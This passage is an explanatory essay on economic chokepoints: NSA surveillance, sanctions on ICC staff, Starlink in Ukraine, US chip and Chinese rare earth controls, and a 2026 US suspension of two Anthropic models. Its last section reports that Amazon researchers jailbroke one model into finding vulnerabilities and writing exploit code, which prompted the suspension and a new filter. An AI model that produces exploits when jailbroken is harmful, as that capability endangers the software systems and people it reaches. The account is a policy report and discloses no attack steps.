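The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, collected internet traffic in two main ways. One was a program called PRISM, which began in 2007 and obtained messages from technology companies by legal order. If the NSA wanted the emails of a suspect in Karachi who used Gmail, it would send the address to Google through the FBI, and Google had to hand over the messages. A special court approved the general rules for choosing foreign targets, but the NSA didn't need a warrant for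 each one. The first newspaper reports, in June 2013, said the agency had direct access to the companies' servers. The companies denied it, and later official reports described a system of orders for particular accounts.

The other method, *upstream collection*, intercepted messages in transit. The NSA required companies such as AT&T, which run the main long-distance lines, to search passing traffic for its targets' addresses. The NSA could therefore find an email between two people in Pakistan who both used a local provider, if the message crossed an American line. According to a 2011 court opinion, the NSA collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under the law that authorized both methods, about 9 percent of them upstream.

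The NSA also obtained data without the companies' knowledge. Google kept copies of its users' data in several countries and sent updates between its data centers over private lines, which the agency tapped. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, described the advantage of having so much of the industry in the United States: "This is a home game for us." European governments spied too, but they had fewer hubs at home and relied on intelligence shared by the United States.

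The public learned of these programs in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. President Barack Obama then ordered the agencies to take foreigners' privacy into account, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The European Union's top court struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance. Google and other companies encrypted the lines between their data centers, which made secret tapping harder.

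PRISM continued after the disclosures. Congress renewed the law behind it in 2018 and 2024, and the number of foreign targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024, according to the US intelligence agencies. Encryption does little to protect users against PRISM, because email providers can usually read the messages they store. The United States lost some trust because of the disclosures, but it kept most of its access because few foreign users left the American companies.

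### From an open internet to denied services

The United States had few legal means of cutting anyone off from the internet because, as Farrell and Newman explain, it had promised in the 1990s to let online businesses regulate themselves. It also had little wish to, since American companies dominated the open internet and several administrations expected it to spread democracy. To persuade other governments not to control the internet, the United States had to restrain itself. An official's request that Twitter postpone maintenance during the 2009 Iranian protests caused controversy, even though it was meant to keep the service running. In 2016 the United States gave up its formal role in overseeing internet domain names.

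The American government always had some legal tools. Sanctions law applies to technology companies as it does to banks, although the government made exceptions so that people in countries such as Iran could still communicate. In October 2019 the software company Adobe announced that it would close every account in Venezuela to comply with an American order. It reversed the decision within weeks, after the American government gave it a license.

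Washington has since used this power more widely. In June 2024 it banned American companies from providing cloud services for business and industrial design software to anyone in Russia, while still allowing ordinary internet communication. Farrell and Newman's account therefore still described American policy on basic connections, but no longer on the services businesses run over them.

The sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague went further because they affected people in allied countries. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister, Yoav Gallant. In February 2025 President Donald Trump authorized sanctions on court staff and imposed them on the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of the year they also covered two deputy prosecutors and eight judges. Americans and American companies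 may not provide services to people under these sanctions, so the US government does not have to order each company to stop.

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had switched to a Swiss provider. Some later accounts wrongly reported that the whole court's email had been shut down. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if only Khan lost access, but they do not show whether Microsoft or the court closed the account.

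Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, said that after the United States sanctioned him in August 2025, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts and Expedia cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. European banks also became unwilling to serve sanctioned people, as they had with Iranian customers. The sanctions did not achieve their aim, at least in 2025. In July the judges refused an Israeli request to withdraw the arrest warrants. The court also planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

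### Europe's search for its own cloud

The episode convinced many European officials that an American order could disrupt their own work. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, to guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the American government without French consent. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened. The CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, lets courts demand data that American companies hold abroad, so keeping the data in Europe is not enough to protect it.

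Europe has only weak alternatives to American cloud providers. Synergy found that European companies had about 15 percent of the European cloud market in 2024, down from 29 percent in 2017, while the three leading American companies had about 70 percent. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services over six years. That is up to €30 million a year, or about 0.05 percent of a market worth about €61 billion.

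Some governments have moved faster. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished transferring more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. Email is one of the easier services to move because any provider can exchange messages with any other, whereas a program written for Amazon's databases may need months of rewriting before it runs elsewhere.

American companies have responded with their own products. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany. EU residents operate it, and it can keep running if it loses contact with the rest of Amazon. This would help in a technical failure or a sudden cutoff. But Amazon still owns it, so it is uncertain how long the European managers could defy an American order to their parent company.

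### Starlink in Ukraine

Elon Musk's company SpaceX has unusually precise control over its satellite internet service, Starlink. It knows where each terminal is and can switch off service in a single small area or for terminals moving above a certain speed. Ukraine began using Starlink soon after Russia invaded in February 2022 and had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025.

In September 2022, Musk refused a request to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea, which prevented Ukraine from using the service to attack Russian ships. The best-known account of the incident, in a 2023 biography by Walter Isaacson, said that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable existing coverage there. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to disable, and Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

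The evidence for an actual shutdown that same month is stronger. *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation reprinted by The Asian Age, cites three people familiar with the order. They said that around 30 September Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was advancing. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connections, artillery struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, which Ukraine retook later that autumn. The sources thought Musk feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it, and Musk had written in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine.

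SpaceX has also acted against Russia. Russian troops obtained terminals through third countries and began mounting them on attack drones at the end of 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked these terminals, and Ukraine drew up a list of approved ones so that its forces could stay connected. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* found that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines.

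Ukraine still could not use Starlink over Russia itself. In August 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Musk considered such use a dangerous escalation. That month Zelensky gave Musk one of Ukraine's highest honours while seeking American help to change Musk's mind, according to PBS News' *Zelenskyy gives Ukraine's Order of Freedom award to Musk* (2026).

In mid-October, Ukrainian drones began losing their connection to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, when they flew faster than about 160 kilometers an hour. The limit hampered strikes in occupied territory and the interception of Russian drones. Arhirova (2026) collected the conflicting explanations in *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'*. Trump denied ordering the restriction and doubted that Musk had. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anyone in the government had asked for it, while Vice President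 JD Vance said it was understandable if Musk did not want to get involved in a war without guidance.

Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield. On 24 October he added that Ukraine had broken the civilian service's terms by using it for lethal attacks, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". A Ukrainian adviser replied that civilian Starlink was already too slow for such strikes (Cook 2026, *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms*). The Telegraph wrote that Musk had proposed the slowdown and Trump had approved it, whereas Reuters traced the instructions to the White House, according to a summary of the press coverage (Sellers 2026, *Musk and Trump Are Behind Restrictions on Ukraine’s Use of Starshield*).

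Trump announced on 22 October that Musk had "put it back". A Ukrainian adviser said the next day that the limits remained, but on 24 October Zelensky reported normal speeds, according to h.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону відмовився розслідувати перебої Starlink і Starshield в Україні* (2026). Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. The office declined, calling the issue a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). In November two Democratic senators gave Musk until the end of the month to confirm that SpaceX was keeping its records.

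Zelensky took the slowdown as an American "message". Washington was pressing for peace talks and wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. But nobody publicly tied restoring service to a concession, and according to Sellers, the limits did not prevent the refinery attacks. If the slowdown was meant as coercion, the demand was unclear, and Ukraine could not be sure whether to satisfy Musk or Trump.

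### Private owners with interests of their own

Farrell and Newman's theory focuses on which state has jurisdiction over a hub and whether that state has institutions able to use it. This can make the company that owns the hub look like a mere instrument. In *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, Gjesvik argues that governments and owners contest control. Gjesvik finds that a fundamental change in the submarine cable market has greatly limited states' authority over the industry's leading companies. Gjesvik wants to keep the theory but extend it to cover the relationship between states and owners.

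Microsoft's record supports the criticism. In 2013 it refused to comply with an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, and in 2016 it won on appeal. In July 2025 it suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on the company. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. That September it disabled some services for a military unit in Israel, an American ally, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Washington had not asked it to do so.

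But the dispute over the Irish emails also shows how a government can win. Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court, and Microsoft had to comply with a new warrant. The United States had jurisdiction over Microsoft all along, but needed more than four years and a new law to make the company obey. Farrell allowed for such resistance in his 2026 conversation with Krugman, when he said the condition was that a great power has "a means of putting pressure" on those who run a chokepoint.

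That pressure is weaker when the government depends on the company too. SpaceX's contracts with the US government, worth about $22 billion, give Washington leverage over the company, but NASA needs SpaceX's spacecraft to carry astronauts. During a quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft. Musk soon withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had to consider whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract.

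## Advanced chips and rare earths: the United States and China

Chips and metals are physical goods that buyers can stockpile, smuggle or eventually learn to make, whereas a bank can lose its connection to SWIFT in an afternoon. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced chips from China, mainly to slow China's progress in AI. China has similar control over rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, motors and missiles. When it restricted their export in 2025, the United States made concessions within months. The chip controls have left China with much less *compute*, the chips and data centers on which AI systems run, than it would otherwise have, but its best AI models are still only months behind American ones.

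### Where the chip supply chain lacks substitutes

Four stages in making an AI chip depend on one or a few companies. Engineers lay out the chip's billions of transistors with design software, which comes mostly from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and from Siemens, whose chip software business is also largely American. Nvidia, another American company, designs most of the processors that train and run AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, along with about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. These machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second to produce EUV light. According to a New Yorker article quoted in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026), doing this even once took decades of research.

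These companies differ somewhat from a hub like SWIFT, which banks join to reach other banks. Nvidia buys from TSMC because nobody else makes chips as well, so TSMC's position is closer to the leverage Hirschman described, in which a customer depends on a supplier it can't replace. But each stage relies on the others, so a government with authority over one company can interfere with trade between the rest.

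### How American rules reach chips made abroad

Export controls normally cover goods that leave a country. The United States also uses the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends its controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. The chip never enters the United States, and no American company buys or sells it. But TSMC's factories use American machines and software, so if the chip is powerful enough, TSMC needs an American license to deliver it. TSMC has a strong reason to comply because it could not keep its factories running without American equipment and spare parts.

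In its case against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, the United States first showed how much Chinese companies depended on American parts. ZTE admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American technology to Iran, then misled officials about punishing the employees responsible. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying it. Within a month ZTE stopped its main operations. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American compliance monitors, and in July it could buy from American companies again. Like BNP Paribas, ZTE faced expensive demands, but losing access would have cost it much more.

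Huawei, a larger Chinese company, was harder to cut off. From May 2019 its American suppliers needed licenses to sell to it, but Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to those chips, and TSMC stopped deliveries that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. Washington offered it no settlement to lift the restrictions, so Huawei worked on finding replacements. In August 2023 it released a phone with a fairly advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, and by 2024 its revenue had nearly returned to its 2020 level.

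### From the 2022 controls to the 2026 rule on remote use

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls from individual companies to the whole country. It restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce them. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make comparable equipment, added their own controls in 2023. The Dutch government had been blocking exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, under American pressure.

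The first rules covered only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia continued selling to China by making a version, the A800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The Commerce Department closed this gap a year later.

Enforcement also depended on TSMC knowing its customers. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon that TSMC had made. The Chinese company Sophgo had ordered the chips, apparently on Huawei's behalf, and outside analysts estimated the number at more than two million.

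In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration introduced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none, and most of the rest, including India, Poland and Switzerland, were limited to roughly 50,000 each through 2027. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

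The Trump administration also loosened the controls on China itself. In January 2026 it began to consider licenses for the H200, a powerful older-generation Nvidia chip, and it approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. This time Beijing limited the imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August Beijing was approving imports case by case and required buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but the government accepted a shortage to protect the market for domestic ones.

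American policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a rule on remote use took effect. Until then, the controls had mainly governed where chips went, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent one in Malaysia over the internet. Data centers anywhere now need a license to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on 2,048 chips of about the same speed.

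An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centers, because the rule counts them together. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), announced the rule and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it.

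### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Chinese factories still can't replace what the controls keep out. Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each one is slower. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) combine the two differences and estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit its most important ways of expanding. Without EUV machines, for example, SMIC has to print the finest layers of a chip in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

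China has made up part of the shortfall with restricted chips. In 2024 and 2025 it recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the difference as a sign of smuggling. Customs figures often differ for other reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, uses Chinese government records and corporate data to trace other routes, including purchases by Chinese universities.

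*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the largest estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. That is about a million chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Newer chips use more power, so the number could be lower.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, the November rule threatens a large part of China's supply, but only if American officials can find out who is really renting the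 chips.

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in their chip production. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Chinese developers can use more chips than Huawei makes, because they also have smuggled, rented and stockpiled Nvidia chips. They also learn from published research and can train their own models on the answers of American ones, a method called *distillation*. But a company with enough chips to train a good model may not have enough to serve many customers or run many experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

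The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers they might never have won from Nvidia. Some analysts expect these chipmakers to supply 90 percent of the domestic market, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* in Tom's Hardware. They could reach that share and still produce far fewer chips than their customers want. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2015, years before the controls, so it would probably have built up these companies anyway, though more slowly.

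The value of a lead of several months depends on what AI can do in that time. Farrell's 2025 Programmable Mutter post, *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, traces the controls to a belief among American officials that artificial general intelligence was close and that the first country to build it would probably win a lasting advantage. A system that could improve itself might turn a short lead into a long one, which would justify the lost sales and Chinese retaliation. Farrell doubted that such AI was near and thought the bet was failing. AI has advanced quickly since then, and in December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* put self-improving AI at the center of the debate over the controls. The possibility of a lasting lead is the strongest reason to keep them. It also means that a partly enforced ban can be worthwhile, since the aim is to slow China down rather than extract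 a promise from it.

### Location checks built into chips

To help enforce export controls, the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key that no other chip has. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometers away. A server in Singapore could thus confirm that a chip was in Malaysia. A reply from Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

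A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Malaysia unless someone extracted its key. A slow connection could make a chip that hasn't been smuggled fail the test, so officials would still have to investigate each failure. The check also doesn't prevent remote use, since a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

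The proposal has already caused trouble for Nvidia in China. In July 2025 Chinese regulators, citing the calls in Congress for tracking, summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip, a less powerful model made for China, contained a "backdoor". Nvidia denied that it did, but buyers who expect the US government to build controls into American chips have one more reason to buy other chips.

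### How China gained control of rare earths

Many countries have deposits of rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. The metals are hard to separate because they are chemically so similar. A refinery may need hundreds of steps, which produce toxic and sometimes radioactive waste. China accepted the pollution, subsidized the industry and sold at prices its competitors could not match. In 2024 it mined about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined about 90 percent and made over 90 percent of the strongest magnets. Until April 2025 the only large American mine sent most of its ore to China for processing.

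China may first have used this position against Japan. In September 2010 the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with its boats near islands claimed by both countries. Traders soon reported that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earths bound for Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September, but shipments reportedly did not return to normal until November. China denied imposing an embargo, and some later studies of trade data found little sign of one, so it is unclear whether rare earths influenced the release.

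Japan responded by investing in Lynas, an Australian mining company, and over the following decade cut China's share of Japanese rare earth imports from about 90 to 60 percent. The United States, the European Union and Japan won a case at the World Trade Organization against China's general export quotas. Few others prepared for a repeat. Prices rose about tenfold and then collapsed, and Molycorp, the owner of the American mine, went bankrupt in 2015.

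In 2010 China had no modern system for deciding which foreign customers could buy its exports. It gained one when its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, after the American measures against ZTE and Huawei. The Ministry of Commerce could now require licenses for particular materials, examine who would use them and retaliate against other countries' export controls. From 2023 it used these powers on gallium, germanium and other materials, usually after new American tariffs or technology restrictions, according to *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026).

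The licenses also gave China information about foreign manufacturers, which often had to describe their products and name their customers to get one. Some companies complained that officials wanted trade secrets. China could therefore learn which factories had no other supplier while deciding whether to supply them. A published control is also useful in bargaining. It has a date and a scope, so a government can suspend it, extend the suspension and ask for something each time. China could not openly do this in 2010 because it denied that there was an embargo.

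### American concessions in 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China required export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It cut supply to almost all countries, not only the United States. By May, its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and several European car-parts suppliers stopped production lines.

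In mid-May both governments lowered their tariffs, but China was slow to issue the licenses. The United States responded by stopping sales of chip design software and jet engine parts to China. In June Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths and could hold American industry's dependence "over our head". In early July the United States lifted the restrictions on design software in return for more magnets. Later that month it again allowed sales of the H20, which it had stopped in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the magnet deal. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for these sales, so rare earths may not have been the only reason.

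China's magnet restrictions worked much faster than the US chip controls because buyers need new magnets more often than new chips. A car factory needs new magnets for every car and may keep only a few weeks' supply. A data center can keep using the same chips for years, so a ban slows its growth but doesn't shut it down. China's demands were also modest. It wanted Washington to withdraw recent measures, which a president could do in a day and present as a trade deal.

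### Nexperia and the truce in Busan

The next round began on 29 September 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a company already on its list. This covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips for cars, because Wingtech, a listed Chinese company, owned it. The next day the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions under a 1952 law. The government said it feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended him.

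On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged about 70 percent of its chips. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda stopped a factory in Mexico. China allowed exports for civilian use again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order. But the company remained split, and its Dutch headquarters refused to send silicon to its Chinese factories. In February 2026 a Dutch court ordered an investigation and kept the chief executive suspended. Nexperia's chips often cost only a few cents and compete with similar products, but they became a chokepoint for several weeks because carmakers have to test and approve a replacement part before using it.

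On 9 October China announced its broadest controls yet. They added five more rare earths and, for the first time, applied to trade between other countries. A German factory selling a motor to Ukraine might need a Chinese license even if the motor contained only traces of Chinese rare earths. This closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

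Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, along with a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington cut a tariff on Chinese goods and suspended its ownership rule for a year, giving up a new restriction on Chinese technology to regain access to materials it had been able to buy a month earlier.

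The truce did not restore normal trade. The White House said China had agreed to lift, in practice, all the controls it had imposed since 2023, but Teer points out that China never announced this. The April license requirements stayed in place, and exports of key materials remained below their earlier levels well into 2026. In November 2026 China extended the suspension of its October controls only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended the suspension of its gallium ban until 27 January but kept a ban on exports for American military use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

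### The economic security dilemma

Farrell, Newman and the political scientist Yeling Tan argued in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 that such measures leave every country less secure. They adapted the *security dilemma*, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed for armed states. When one state buys weapons to protect itself, its neighbor can't be sure they are only for defense and buys its own, so both end up in more danger. In Farrell's summary, governments now focus on how many chokepoints they and their rivals control and neglect what happens when many countries build this power at once.

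The events of 2025 fit this argument well. American officials described the ownership rule as closing a loophole, but China saw it as a sudden extension of the restrictions to thousands more companies. Ten days later China announced controls that threatened factories around the world. The next round could involve ASML, because Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which aims to stop the company from selling China even its older lithography machines. The act would also restrict sales by Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of other chipmaking equipment. China might respond by withholding rare earths, which could harm European and Japanese factories even though the United States made the decision.

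The argument is weaker as a guide to what one government should do alone. If China would use rare earths to get its way regardless of American policy, restraint would only weaken Washington's bargaining position. In *Weaponizing Interdependence*, Setser draws a similar lesson from China's success, and considers its use of critical minerals against Trump's tariffs a more important precedent than the tariffs themselves. Teer wants the United States and its allies to jointly threaten further restrictions on China's access to their markets and chip technology, so that China will hesitate to cut supplies again. The Busan truce somewhat supports this view, since both sides stepped back once each had shown how much it could hurt the other.

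Some measures protect a country without giving it a way to coerce others. Japan, for example, reduced its dependence on China by helping Lynas produce rare earths elsewhere. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the owner of the American mine and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, so that cheap Chinese supplies could not bankrupt it as they had helped to bankrupt Molycorp. Teer considers such support essential but too narrow, because China also dominates batteries, some chemicals and older types of chips. He proposes coordinated tariffs and purchasing rules that would give producers outside China enough customers to survive. Chip controls are harder to make purely defensive, because the United States protects its lead in AI by holding China back.

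## The suspension of American frontier AI models in June 2026

Chip controls limit the AI models that other countries can build. In June 2026 the United States went further and cut foreigners off from two finished *frontier models* (those among the most capable then available), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The San Francisco company Anthropic had released them three days earlier. It had to turn them off for everyone, including Americans, and the controls lasted 18 days.

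### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took the form of a license requirement, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for ignoring it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide, while its older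 models stayed available.

The order against foreign users also cut off Americans because Anthropic had no list of which users were foreign, whereas SWIFT knew which Iranian banks to disconnect in 2012. Even parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. Officials had told the company only verbally about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign agency could use a jailbreak to turn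 the public Fable 5 into a hacking tool.

Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak, which got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order followed about a day later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 American and allied cyber experts also called for an end to the restrictions within a week, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

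### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The Commerce Department treated use of Fable 5 from abroad as an export of the model. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug, for example, the request goes to a data center, the model works out an answer there, and only text comes back.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the order. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get a license when there is an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use in certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote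 use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

The department could argue that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules do not count it as an export when a company in the United States gives a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from that version.

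An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the US House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

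Doubtful legal authority was enough in this case, although Farrell and Newman had expected a government to need suitable laws before it could use a hub. Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening despite disagreeing with it, whereas Microsoft had spent years fighting an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all were American. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity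 News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse, and computing power for tests. It will also share its reports on attackers with officials before publishing them, so the settlement gives Washington somewhat more information about what passes through the company's systems.

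### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and together with the model's design they make up the whole working system. Users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, which stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Every answer requires a new calculation on those servers, so the operator can end access by refusing the next request. Unlike a car factory short of magnets, users have no stock to draw on.

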